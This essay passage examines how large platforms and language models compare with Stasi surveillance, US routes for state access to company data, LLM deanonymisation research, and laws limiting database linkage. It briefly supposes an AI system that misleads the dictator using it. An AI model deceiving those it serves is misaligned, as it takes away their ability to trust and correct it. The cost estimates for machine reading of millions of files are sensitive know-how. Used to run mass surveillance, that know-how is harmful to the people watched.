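Language models make such guesses much cheaper, because nobody has to collect thousands of questionnaires first. For *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave models the more than 435,000 advertisements that 891 people had seen online. The models guessed people's party preference, education and employment from these advertisements alone, and did so better than census averages could. They also did at least as well as human judges, at less than a two-hundredth of the cost. The platform had chosen the advertisements, so they revealed its own picture of each user.

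Personality seems to be harder to infer. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?*, gave three models the transcripts of 555 interviews. The models' scores never correlated above 0.27 with people's self-reported personality scores, well below what Youyou and colleagues got from likes. One of the three was a small, cheap model and all are now old, so current ones might do better. For now, the evidence that AI can read someone's character is much weaker than the evidence that it can work out their circumstances or even, as Lermen and colleagues showed with Hacker News users, their name.

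### Filing cabinets the size of Russia

In 2013 OpenDataCity, a Berlin data journalism agency, published an interactive map called *Stasi versus NSA*. It assumed that a filing cabinet takes up 0.4 square metres and holds 30,000 pages, or about 120 megabytes of text. The Stasi's files would fill 48,000 cabinets and cover about three football pitches. The NSA was then building a data centre in Utah that, by one estimate, could hold five zettabytes, or five trillion gigabytes. Printed out, that much data would fill 42 trillion cabinets and cover 17 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Russia.

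The map was an effective illustration, but its figure of five zettabytes was a guess. Engineers who looked at the building's plans for Forbes that summer estimated that it could hold 12 exabytes at most, about 400 times less. With that figure, the cabinets would cover an area about the size of Switzerland. The engineers' estimate was also of the storage space available, not the amount of data stored.

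The bigger problem is that the comparison measures knowledge by data volume. A minute of high-definition video takes up about 120 megabytes, as much as a cabinet holding 60 Stasi files. A platform that stores a minute of holiday video gains a cabinet's worth of data but learns almost nothing, whereas a line stating someone's religion takes up a few bytes and can reveal more. A better measure of knowledge is how many questions about a given person the data holder can answer, how quickly, and how often correctly.

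### The two compared

| | Stasi in 1989 | Large platform today |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Basic data on all residents, a name index of six million people, detailed files on far fewer | Up to several billion users, and many people whom those users mention |
| Content | Informants' reports, copied letters, wiretaps, official records | Searches, locations, contacts, messages, purchases, chatbot conversations, inferred traits |
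| Accuracy | Uneven, with much trivia and hearsay | High for recorded clicks and places, often poor for inferred traits |
| Speed of search | By name, through two card indexes; without a name, sometimes over a year | Seconds, by name or by content, if the company has built the tool |
| Consent | None | Often a click on terms that few people read |
| Purpose | Keeping the ruling party in power | Selling advertising and subscriptions |
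| Secrecy | People could not see their files until the dictatorship had fallen | Users can download much of their data, but not everything the company infers |
| Power to punish | Prison, lost careers, covert harassment | Closing accounts and hiding posts |

Helbing and Balietti's claim clearly holds for coverage. At the end of 2024, Meta had about 74,000 employees, fewer than the Stasi, and more than 3.3 billion people used its services every day, or some 45,000 users per employee. The claim also holds for searching, because a platform can search for everyone who wrote a certain phrase or was in a certain street, which the Stasi could hardly do with index cards.

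It is less clear whether platforms know more about each individual. A platform probably knows more about an ordinary person than the Stasi knew about an ordinary East German, on whom it often had little more than an entry in the population database. But the Stasi may well have known more about a leading dissident. Its officers could search her flat while she was out, recruit her friends, and ask an informant to bring up a subject and report what she said. Platforms collect a lot of data about what people do on screens, but much less about their conversations at home.

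The word "know" also overstates what a platform does. A company's computers may store a user's confession of an affair for years without any employee reading it, whereas by the time a Stasi officer opened a file, somebody had already decided that the person was worth watching.

### What the Stasi could do with a file

Third Bit argues that people tell social media and AI more than the Stasi could have hoped to learn, and that some pay a subscription to do so, whereas the Stasi had to recruit informants. Platforms also collect data on everyone in advance, while the Stasi normally had to take an interest in someone before it collected much about them. If a government later gets access to a platform's data, it can look back over ten years of the life of someone who interested nobody at the time.

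The same article says that platforms differ from the Stasi in purpose and legal status but have the same aims. The claim about aims goes too far, because the article describes the Stasi's goal as finding, isolating and destroying anyone who might organise opposition, and a company that sells advertising has no reason to want that.

The case against comparing platforms with secret services starts with what the services did to the people they kept files on. The physicist Werner Hartmann founded East Germany's centre for microelectronics in 1961. According to the Mozilla article, the Stasi spied on his private life for twenty years and never found firm evidence of political dissent. After a close colleague tried to flee to the West, the Stasi still accused Hartmann of complicity. He lost his post and 84% of his salary, and could never do research in the country again. The outcome did not depend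 on how good the Stasi's data was. The article concludes that the Stasi's "criminal energy" was more dangerous than its files.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because the Stasi did use what it learned. In the 1970s the government wanted international recognition and found open repression embarrassing. As a chapter in Münkel's *Staatssicherheit* (2015) explains, the Stasi then relied more on *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition". It studied opposition groups closely to find ways of splitting them or making them harmless, and also used such methods to demoralise individuals. This required knowing who was jealous of whom and who was in debt. In *From scraps of paper to mountains of files*, Soutschek (2025) writes that the mass of information seems almost futile today, but that the Stasi regularly used its files to persecute dissidents.

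Nobody could take the Stasi to court. In the early 1960s even the ruling party complained that the Stasi was arresting people without warrants and searching homes without a prosecutor's order, but it barely reacted. People's fear that the Stasi knew everything added to its power, whereas platforms do better if their users forget that anyone is recording them.

A platform's own punishments are milder but not trivial. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account, so he lost his emails, contacts and phone number. The police investigated and cleared him, but the New York Times reported in 2022 that Google still refused to restore the account. He could go to a newspaper and open an account with another company the same day. Schettler and Seewald had no such options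 when the Stasi imprisoned them over a few hundred leaflets and a typewriter.

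## How can a state get and analyse what companies hold?

Governments have powers that platforms lack, such as arrest, so the risk to individuals depends heavily on how easily officials can obtain the data platforms store. Many of the largest platforms are American, and American law sets very different standards for officials depending on how they seek the data.

| Route | What officials must show | Who decides |
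|---|---|---|
| Subpoena, for names, addresses and login times | The data are relevant to an investigation | Usually a prosecutor |
| Court order, for records such as whom someone emailed | Specific facts suggesting that the records matter to the case | A judge |
| Warrant, for messages, files and phone locations | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | A judge |
| Section 702, for foreigners' communications | The target is a foreigner abroad, and the purpose is foreign intelligence | Intelligence agencies, under procedures that a court approves once a year |
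| Purchase from a data broker | Nothing | The agency itself |
| Emergency disclosure | Someone may die or suffer serious injury | The company |

### Court orders

OpenAI's report on government requests for the first half of 2025 lists 119 requests for account details, 26 for the content of conversations and one emergency request. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but such numbers can grow quickly. A geofence warrant makes a company hand over data on every phone that was near a crime scene. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

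The case began with a bank robbery in Virginia in 2019. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant for Google's location records of every phone within 150 metres of the bank, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Google first supplied the locations without names. The officers chose the phones that interested them, got two hours of movements for each, then asked for the names of three users. Prosecutors charged one of them, Okello Chatrie.

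The government relied on two Supreme Court rulings from the 1970s, which held that people lose constitutional protection for bank records and dialled numbers because they hand them to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend this rule to a week of phone locations. In June 2026, it decided by six votes to three that obtaining even two hours of them is a search, which normally requires a warrant. A two-hour limit restrains officers very little, because they can pick any two hours from a complete record. The majority also thought that switching on a phone service does not mean someone wants to share their movements with Google.

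Justice Alito argued in dissent that two hours of data centred on a public place reveal much less than the records in *Carpenter*. The majority replied that the data had shown people's trips to private homes, a school and a hospital.

The Court left the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was valid. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, point out that the Court also set no limits for other searches that start without a suspect, such as a demand to identify everyone who typed certain words into a search engine or chatbot. In October 2025, Forbes reported a related case in which American investigators knew two harmless prompts that a suspect had given ChatGPT and asked OpenAI to identify the user.

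In July 2025, before the judges ruled, Google moved users' location histories from its servers to their phones. It says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. The ruling matters more for companies that still keep such data on their servers.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the government make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. House Intelligence Committee Democrats put the number of targets at 350,000 and stress that the agencies capture information on an American only if a target is talking to or about that person.

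With so many targets, this still sweeps in many Americans' messages, and the FBI can search the collected messages for an American's name without a warrant. Goitein (2026), who works on surveillance law at the Brennan Center, told Congress that the FBI has failed to track all its searches, so it may run many more than it reports. She also objected to a 2024 law that greatly widened the range of companies the government can compel to help.

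Courts disagree about whether searching Section 702 data for Americans requires a warrant. A federal judge in New York ruled in December 2024 that it does, unless a recognised exception applies, but the secret court that supervises the programme has rejected that argument, as Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April and the path for reauthorization* recounts. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that a warrant requirement would make intelligence collection difficult, if not impossible. Michigan Public (2026) reports that, by the government's account, Section 702 supplies information for over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. That figure is good evidence that spying on foreigners is useful, but it does not measure how much the searches for Americans contribute.

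Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress could not agree on its renewal. The surveillance continued because existing court approvals remain in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), a fact sheet from the privacy group EPIC, gives that expiry date as March 2027. After that, the agencies would generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and it would be impractical to write the 350,000 applications this would require.

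Two Republican committee chairs have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap, if necessary. The senior Democrats on both intelligence committees want Congress to renew the law before new members take office in January 2027, Common Dreams reports, while critics insist on a warrant requirement and a ban on buying Americans' data.

### Buying the data

Officials who cannot get a warrant can sometimes buy the data instead. The FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it still buys location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). Its director, Kash Patel, said the purchases were lawful and had led to "some valuable intelligence", according to My Privacy Blog. Immigration and border agencies have spent tens of millions of dollars on commercial surveillance. RSN's *US Lawmakers Move to Kill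 the FBI’s Warrantless Wiretap Access* lists a $22.8 million contract for a Thomson Reuters database and purchases of real-time phone locations.

The government can buy personal data from brokers because of a gap in a 1986 law. The law forbids phone and email companies to give customers' records to the government without legal process, but it does not cover most data brokers or many app makers. The maker of a weather app can therefore sell records of a user's movements to a broker, who can sell them to the police. Phone companies have less freedom to sell. In June 2026 the Supreme Court backed fines on AT&T and Verizon for selling access to their customers' locations, as Techdirt reported.

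Neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* settled whether the government needs a warrant to buy such data, as Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) explains. In both cases officials forced a company to hand over records, whereas a broker sells them willingly. Laperruque and Ringrose think the reasoning in *Chatrie* should also cover purchases, because someone who installs a flashlight app has not agreed to share her movements with the state. They still expect years of litigation, since people rarely find out that an agency has bought their data and so rarely have grounds to sue.

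The immigration agency ICE argues that the locations it buys are linked only to an advertising number, not a phone number. This is a weak defence, because a phone's movements usually reveal whose it is. Defenders have a better argument when they say the police should be able to buy what any advertiser can, but the police, unlike advertisers, can put people in prison.

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would ban police and intelligence agencies from buying location data and certain other sensitive records, according to the Brennan Center (2026). The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Another bill in the U.S. Congress, H.R. 7901, would stop federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers and extend Section 702 by four years. It would also require a warrant to search messages collected under Section 702 for Americans,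 except in emergencies, according to Rep. Lofgren's office. In August 2026 the bill was still in committee with no vote scheduled, according to the bill tracker Modern Action, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January.

The full extent of this data buying is unknown. An official working group cited by the Brennan Center warned that no one in the intelligence community knows exactly what the agencies have bought or how they use it. In November 2026, *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) was still calling on Congress to make federal law enforcement disclose its purchases.

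### Emergencies and company sales

American law lets a company give the police a user's messages without any legal order if it believes in good faith that someone could die or suffer serious injury. Amazon told a senator in July 2022 that its doorbell company, Ring, had given police recordings in this way 11 times that year without the owners' consent. OpenAI said in 2025 that it may report users who seem about to seriously harm others. In such cases, someone could die while the police wait for a judge. But the company alone decides how serious the danger is, and the user may never learn that the company shared their data.

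A company's files can also pass to a new owner. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI companions, announced bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

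In early December a buyer won Character.ai at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company stated in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that users' data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of anyone under 18. If the court approves the sale, adults' conversations will go to an owner they did not choose. There is no sign that a government is behind the purchase, but the new owner will decide whether to contest a subpoena or report a user in an emergency.

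### What it costs to read a million files

Until recently, a government that had obtained all these data still needed people to read them. Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, notes that the Stasi checked all the mail arriving from the West but could not check all the mail going out. In 2002 the US Defense Department planned a programme called Total Information Awareness to combine bank, tax, medical, phone and travel records. Its goal, according to one presentation, was to "read everything without reading everything". The government officially cancelled the programme in 2003 after public criticism, but the software of the time could hardly have met that goal.

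Suppose a government has a million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on each of a million people. Each file contains about 750,000 words, which take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading all the files takes 50 million hours, or about 28,000 working years of 1,800 hours each. The 2,192 Stasi officers who worked on the post in 1989 would have needed almost 13 years.

A language model could read everything for $100,000 at ten cents per million tokens, the price Google charged for its small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 2025. OpenAI charged half as much for GPT-5 nano. Writing a 500-token summary of each person would add $200 at 40 cents per million tokens. A stronger model at $3 per million tokens would cost $3 million, still a small fraction of a year's wages for 28,000 people.

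The main limit is errors. Suppose 100 of the million people are planning an attack, and the model flags 90% of them but also 1% of everybody else. Its list would have about 10,000 names, and only 90 of those people would be planning an attack. Müller makes the same point about an American list of more than 200,000 terrorism suspects, arguing that nearly all of them must have been innocent. A stronger model could reread the 10,000 flagged files for about $30,000, but it may well repeat some of the first model's mistakes, such as misunderstanding a joke.

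A government looking for its critics would get a much more accurate list, because there are more critics than terrorists. If the same model searched for the 20,000 people who support the protests against the mine, it would find 18,000 of them and wrongly flag 9,800 others. About 35% of the people on the list would be there by mistake, compared with 99% in the search for terrorists. Cheap automated reading is therefore poorly suited to catching terrorists and better suited to finding political opponents, especially for a government that doesn't mind punishing some of the wrong people.

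The estimate also assumes that the government already has the text. A company cannot hand over readable messages if it stores them only in encrypted form and doesn't have the key. A model may also overlook one important sentence in a very long file.

Language models can also help identify people from text that doesn't name them. Lermen and colleagues built an agent that identified most of a group of Hacker News users for a few dollars each. In other tests, they matched accounts between two collections of text. Their method found up to 68% of the true matches while 90% of its answers were right, whereas the best older method found almost none. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li took 24 interviews with scientists from an anonymised set that Anthropic had published. Using an ordinary commercial model with web search, Li linked six of the interviews to particular scientific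 works, and so to their authors.

Scientists who describe their own research are easy to identify, and so are people who post for years under one pseudonym. When d'Entremont and colleagues looked for named people in Google's anonymised search data, they found fewer than one in a thousand. People seem to be identifiable far more often from what they write about themselves than from their searches.

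### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Senator Ron Wyden called the FBI's purchases "particularly dangerous" because AI can comb through so much private information, according to Developments Today's *The Loophole at the Heart of American Surveillance*. The same concern led to a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Department insisted on the right to use it for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Department designated it a supply-chain risk, which can bar a company from military contracts.

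The Department said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, and that a supplier should not dictate how the military operates. One argument for its position is democratic, since voters can remove a government but not an AI company's management. A commander also needs to know that a tool will not stop working during an operation because its maker disapproves.

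Amodei replied in his public statement on the dispute that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and contacts without a warrant. If so, the Department could obey the law and still do what Anthropic calls mass surveillance. The two sides defined mass surveillance differently, and much of their disagreement about it would disappear if Congress banned these purchases. Anthropic did not object to lawful intelligence work abroad.

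In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

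Even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect Americans only a little. Within days of the Department's break with Anthropic, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department, and anyone can download capable models whose makers cannot control how people use them. A company's refusal can delay surveillance or draw attention to it, but cannot prevent it while other suppliers are willing to help.

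### Central control and the people who might refuse

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that AI could remove a weakness of dictatorships. In the twentieth century, no central office could process all the information it collected, so countries that left decisions to many people and firms did better. Machine learning works better with more data, and a state that ignores privacy can put a billion people's records into one database. In medical research, for example, he says a government with everyone's DNA and health records would have a great advantage over one with partial records on a million people.

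The advantage of a larger database depends on the question. For a simple average, such as the share of people who smoke, a random sample of a million is accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point, so a billion records would add nothing useful. For a gene variant that one person in a million carries, the smaller database has about one case and the larger one about a thousand. Harari's medical example is therefore a good one, but it does not show that a central planner would run an economy well. People also lie to a government that punishes them for honest answers, and more computing power does not correct a false report. In his later book *Nexus* (2024), Harari adds that dictators may find AI hard to control, because a system that misleads the dictator can mislead the whole state.

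Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that leaders who can replace officials and soldiers with AI no longer need their cooperation. In a surveillance agency with thousands of employees, some may refuse orders, work slowly or talk to a journalist. If each employee has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing an illegal programme in any year, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 63% in an agency with 1,000 employees, compared with about 1% in one with ten employees and a language model.

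Officials have rarely refused orders openly. No Dutch municipality sabotaged the registration of Jews, and most officials who helped to misuse records did so for ordinary career reasons. Leaks have mattered more, because one is enough. A warning saved most of Denmark's Jews, and Snowden could act without his colleagues' agreement. If models replace officials, losing people who might leak is therefore probably more serious than losing people who might refuse. A model could also refuse an order if its maker trained it to, but a government is unlikely to buy one that would.

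### Is being read by a machine a loss of privacy?

When a model scans a woman's messages and finds nothing of interest, no human reads them. The American judge Richard Posner argued in 2005 that a machine's processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy". Müller tries to refute this with a dilemma. If the machine understands the messages, something other than the woman now knows her secrets, and she has lost privacy. If it doesn't, a person has to examine the results before anyone can act on them, and she loses privacy then. He adds that a machine's flagging of something as suspicious is too unreliable to justify that examination, so officials should need the same legal authority as for any other access to private information.

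The second half of the dilemma is weaker now than when Müller wrote the paper in 2007. A government could now use a model to assess the woman and another program to delay her residence permit. She would be worse off even if the model understood nothing and no official ever saw her file. The argument also covers only the people the machine flags. In the search for attackers, no person would open about 990,000 of the million files, and Posner could reply that the machine had protected those people from human readers.

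It seems more useful to ask who receives the results and what they can do with them. Few people mind a spam filter reading all their email, because it is there for their benefit and nobody else sees the results. A police model's results go to someone who can arrest them, and the police can run it on the same files next year with different instructions for another $100,000. Someone who does not know what the police are using it to find has good reason to write less freely, even if it never flags her. In Pettit's terms, she is under the power of whoever instructs the model.

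The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Chatrie* fits this view better than it fits Posner's, though the Court did not have to consider language models. The Court held that whether something counts as a search does not depend on what it finds. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house. By the same logic, police who obtained a million people's messages from a company and had a model read them would have searched all million people, including those whose files no officer opened.

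## Which laws limit the linking of databases?

Warrant rules control how officials get records from companies, but government offices already hold tax, health and police files on nearly everyone. Other laws determine whether one office may share its records with another and whether anyone may link them. Many of these laws originated in public outrage over two plans to link government records, one American and one French.

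### The National Data Center and SAFARI

In April 1965 a committee of American social scientists asked the federal government to set up a national data center. Kraus (2013), in *Statistical Dèjá Vu*, recounts that 20 federal agencies then held more than 600 major datasets on some 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers often could not find out which datasets existed. Edgar Dunn, a consultant the government hired to study the idea, concluded that collecting the tapes in one building would achieve little unless researchers could connect the records on them.

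The planners wanted statistics, not files on individuals. But linking records requires a way to recognise the same person in each, and one supporter told the Senate in 1967 that this would probably be the social security number. Congress held hearings on the plan, and Time reported that the chairman of the House subcommittee, Cornelius Gallagher, saw it as a "computerized fact vampire". The government never built the center. Kraus concludes that researchers must explain their plans better to the public. Better explanations would address only part of the problem, because many people feared what a later government might do with the data, and researchers could not promise anything about that.

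In March 1974 the newspaper Le Monde revealed, under a headline that called it a hunt for the French, that officials were working on a system called SAFARI, which would identify each person by the same number in all public registers. The number came from a register of everyone born in France. The national statistics office had begun this register after the war and had been moving it onto magnetic tape since 1970. The prime minister forbade ministries to link any more files without his permission, and the government appointed a commission.

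The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) found few cases in which computers had already harmed people's freedom, but it expected the danger to grow as ministries finished their large new systems. After some hesitation, it advised against banning a common identification number. Software could already match the names and postal addresses in nearly all government files, so the commission considered the protection from a ban largely illusory. It conceded that such matching was slower, more expensive and less reliable than matching by number. A ban would therefore make linking harder, but it would also attach more records to the wrong people.

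The commission wanted each public system to be based on a published legal act that listed the systems it exchanged data with. Any new link would need a new act, and an independent body would check whether the link fitted the purpose of the data. Health records would have a separate number. The commission also recommended deciding in advance which files to make unusable in an emergency and who would do it, which could have helped the Netherlands in 1940.

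A law of 1978 created the independent body, known as the CNIL. According to Vitalis, in *Informatique et liberté*, the government kept SAFARI but renamed it the "identification register of natural persons". In a 1977 text in the papers of the French Sénat, Communists had objected that the CNIL would not be independent and that the exceptions for state security and the public interest were too broad. Later events support the second objection. Since 2004 the CNIL has had only an advisory role on new police and security files. In 2016 the government used a decree to create a database of photographs and fingerprints for almost 60 million holders of passports and identity cards, although the CNIL had asked for a debate in parliament. The CNIL can fine companies but not the French state.

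### The US Privacy Act, rule by rule

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, partly in response to the data center plan. The Act's supporters wanted to make a central government dossier on each citizen "legally impossible", according to the history in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). The Act sets conditions for federal agencies but does not ban central databases outright.

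| Subject | What the agency must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Get a person's written consent before passing on a record, even to another agency | About a dozen exceptions |
| Routine use | If it discloses without consent under this exception, do so only for a purpose compatible with the original one | The agency draws up its own list of routine uses |
| Public notice | Publish what each system contains, where the data come from and who uses them, and take comments for 30 days before a new use | Few people read the notices, and the agency can go ahead despite objections |
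| Access and correction | Show people their records and correct mistakes | Police and intelligence agencies can exempt many systems |
| Quality | Keep records accurate enough to be fair, and where practicable collect damaging facts from the person directly | People rarely learn which record led to a decision |
| Social security numbers | Not deny anyone a right for refusing to give the number | Other laws require the number for taxes and many benefits |

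The routine-use exception matters most for linking. Tax officials could hardly work if they needed written consent for every payment they sent through the Treasury. But the exception only requires a disclosure to be "compatible" with the purpose for which the data was collected, and that word is flexible. In 1977 the federal health department compared lists of government employees with welfare rolls to find fraud. The employees had not provided their payroll details for that purpose, but the government still treated the disclosure as a routine use.

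*Senate Report No. 93-1183* describes a U.S. Senate bill that would have created a commission to examine plans for new data banks and report dangerous ones to Congress and the president. The final law set up only a temporary study commission, so enforcement depends mainly on people who sue. They can ask a court to order an agency to show them a record or correct it. To win damages for an unlawful disclosure, they must prove that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully and that they suffered a loss.

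Agencies can break the US Privacy Act without having to compensate the person affected. A pilot named Stanmore Cooper hid his HIV infection from the aviation authority but disclosed it to the Social Security Administration when he applied for disability benefits. In 2002 investigators found him by comparing the names of about 45,000 pilots with Social Security files. A court held that the agencies had broken the Act, but in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) the Supreme Court decided by five votes to three that it does not cover emotional distress, so he received nothing. Distress and embarrassment are the most common results of a wrongful disclosure, so the ruling leaves most victims without compensation. Officials do have a reason to want such comparisons, since passengers have an obvious interest in whether a pilot has lied about his health.

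A challenge to a whole system can achieve more than a claim for damages. In June 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia annulled an overhaul of the government's citizenship-checking system, relying partly on the Privacy Act.

### The Computer Matching Act

By the 1980s agencies were regularly comparing each other's files, and in 1988 Congress added rules to govern this. An agency that discloses records for a matching programme needs a written agreement with the recipient that states the purpose, the legal authority and the expected savings. A board inside each agency must approve the agreement. The recipient may not copy the records or pass them on unless the programme or another law requires it.

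The most useful rule for individuals normally bars an agency from cutting someone's benefits based on a match alone. The agency must first verify the information, tell the person and give her time to object, so that it can catch a wrong link before the error does harm.

Section 9 of the US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 provides that nothing in the Act authorises a national data bank that combines records from different agencies, or direct links between their computers. An agency therefore cannot cite the Act as permission to build such a data bank, but the section does not ban one, and Congress can permit it in another law. The Act also covers mainly benefit programmes and federal payrolls, and exempts many comparisons of records for statistics, tax and criminal investigations. The boards that approve matching agreements consist of the agency's own officials, who have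 little reason to refuse a programme that their superiors want.

### The German census judgment

West Germany planned to question every household in April 1983. The census forms asked about religion, work, housing and the journey to work, and people who refused risked a fine. The law also let municipalities use the answers to correct their residents' registers, and let ministries and local authorities receive individual records without names. After protests and more than a thousand complaints, the Federal Constitutional Court halted the census two weeks before it was due.

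The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) observes that computers now allowed an office to keep a fact indefinitely, find it within seconds and combine it with facts from elsewhere into a nearly complete profile, which the person could neither check nor control. The judges feared this would deter people from joining demonstrations and citizens' initiatives, and thought that would harm everybody because a democracy needs citizens who take part. They cited no studies, and later evidence only partly supports their prediction.

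The judges derived the right to informational self-determination from this. The right has limits, because people live in a community and information about them is also about the world they share. The state may restrict it for an overriding public interest, but only through a clear law that goes no further than necessary and includes safeguards, such as independent data protection officers.

The judges also held that no data is insignificant once it can be linked. A postcode reveals little by itself, but linking it with other data can identify the patient in an unnamed hospital record. The judges therefore considered how officials could use a piece of information as well as how intimate it was. If the state forces people to give information about themselves, the law must define the purpose precisely, and officials may not store the data for undefined future purposes. This rule, known as purpose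 limitation, applies even when one authority asks another for help. Tax officials and the police cannot freely use each other's files merely because both work for the state. German lawyers call this separation between authorities the informational separation of powers.

The judges set a different rule for statistics, since nobody can list every future use of a census. They allowed broad collection but required secrecy, early deletion of names and addresses, and anonymisation as soon as possible. Using the same answers for administration would undermine these protections. The judges therefore struck down the provision that allowed census answers to be used to correct the residents' register, because the answers could then reach every office that received data from it. The law forbade officials to use the answers against the person who gave them, but the judges thought this was not enough.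 They also struck down the transfers of data without names, partly because the remaining details made people easy to identify.

The judges accepted the census questions, including the one about religion, and allowed researchers to use records without names or addresses. They did not consider linking existing registers a less intrusive alternative to the census, and warned that a uniform personal number could make it possible to build the profiles they feared. According to IAPP's *Privacy Law and History* (2013), the government held the census in 1987 under a revised law, which the Court upheld.

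Anyone whose rights a law directly affects can bring such a complaint, and the Court can declare the law void for everybody, a far stronger remedy than the damages Cooper sought. But under the judgment, a government can still link data lawfully by passing a clear statute with a good enough reason.

### Police analysis platforms since 2023

Hesse was the first German state to buy Gotham, an analysis program from the American company Palantir, and then passed a law to permit its use (Bäuerle, 2026, *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*). The police used the resulting platform, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year to search previously separate databases. Hamburg passed a similar law but had not used it.

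In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found the Hesse and Hamburg laws on automated data analysis by the police unconstitutional. According to the Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the police may reuse data for the same task and to protect the same interests. To use data for a new purpose, they generally need a reason that would have justified collecting the data for that purpose. A witness's address from a burglary file is therefore not automatically available for every later investigation.

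Analysis can also produce knowledge that no single file contains, and the judges treated this as a separate intrusion that needs its own justification. The more data the police may include, and the freer their methods, the stronger that justification has to be. Open-ended analysis requires an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. If the law limits data and methods so tightly that officers learn only what they could have found out more slowly by hand, purpose limitation may be enough to justify the analysis.

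The Hesse and Hamburg laws set almost no limits on data or methods, and would have allowed self-learning systems that look for statistical anomalies. The judges assessed what the laws permitted, so it did not matter that the police did not yet have such software. This was far-sighted, given how fast the software has improved since. The Hamburg provision became void at once. Hesse could keep using its provision until 30 September 2023, but officers had to explain each search in writing and leave out data from wiretaps and similar measures.

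Bavaria's interior minister announced on the day of the judgment that he would write a legal basis for his own state's new system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Other governments followed with what Bäuerle calls a wave of new laws. He notes that the Court had also demanded improvements instead of rejecting the method altogether in almost three dozen earlier decisions on security agencies' data powers.

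Critics think the new laws repeat the old faults. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of the limits that the Court described, especially those on which data the police may include. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that the violation begins before anyone runs a search. To prepare the analysis, the police permanently pool data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders, and the laws set neither a time limit nor a threshold for doing so. This seems to be the stronger objection, because a later government could change the rules on searches and use the data already pooled.

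Two of the new laws face constitutional complaints, including one that the civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) filed against Bavaria's. The federal government wants similar powers for its own police forces, and Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, complains that the government's bills leave open how people can defend themselves in court. A further draft would let investigators analyse data in criminal cases. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, criticises it for setting low thresholds and not requiring a judge's approval. The federal powers were still being planned in October 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026).

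Dirk Peglow, chairman of a German detectives' union, called on the states after the ruling to pass constitutional rules quickly, saying that his colleagues were fighting criminal and terrorist networks with the methods of twenty years ago. The think tank interface notes that the 2023 ruling does not directly bind the intelligence services, and that people can hardly challenge how the services analyse their data because they often do not know how it is done.

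### Limits on a single personal number

Article 35 of Portugal's constitution, adopted in 1976, two years after the end of the dictatorship, forbids giving citizens a single national number. The Constitutional Court can strike down a law that introduces one, so a government would need to amend the constitution, which takes the votes of two thirds of parliament. The article also restricts the computer processing of data on political views, religion and ethnic origin.

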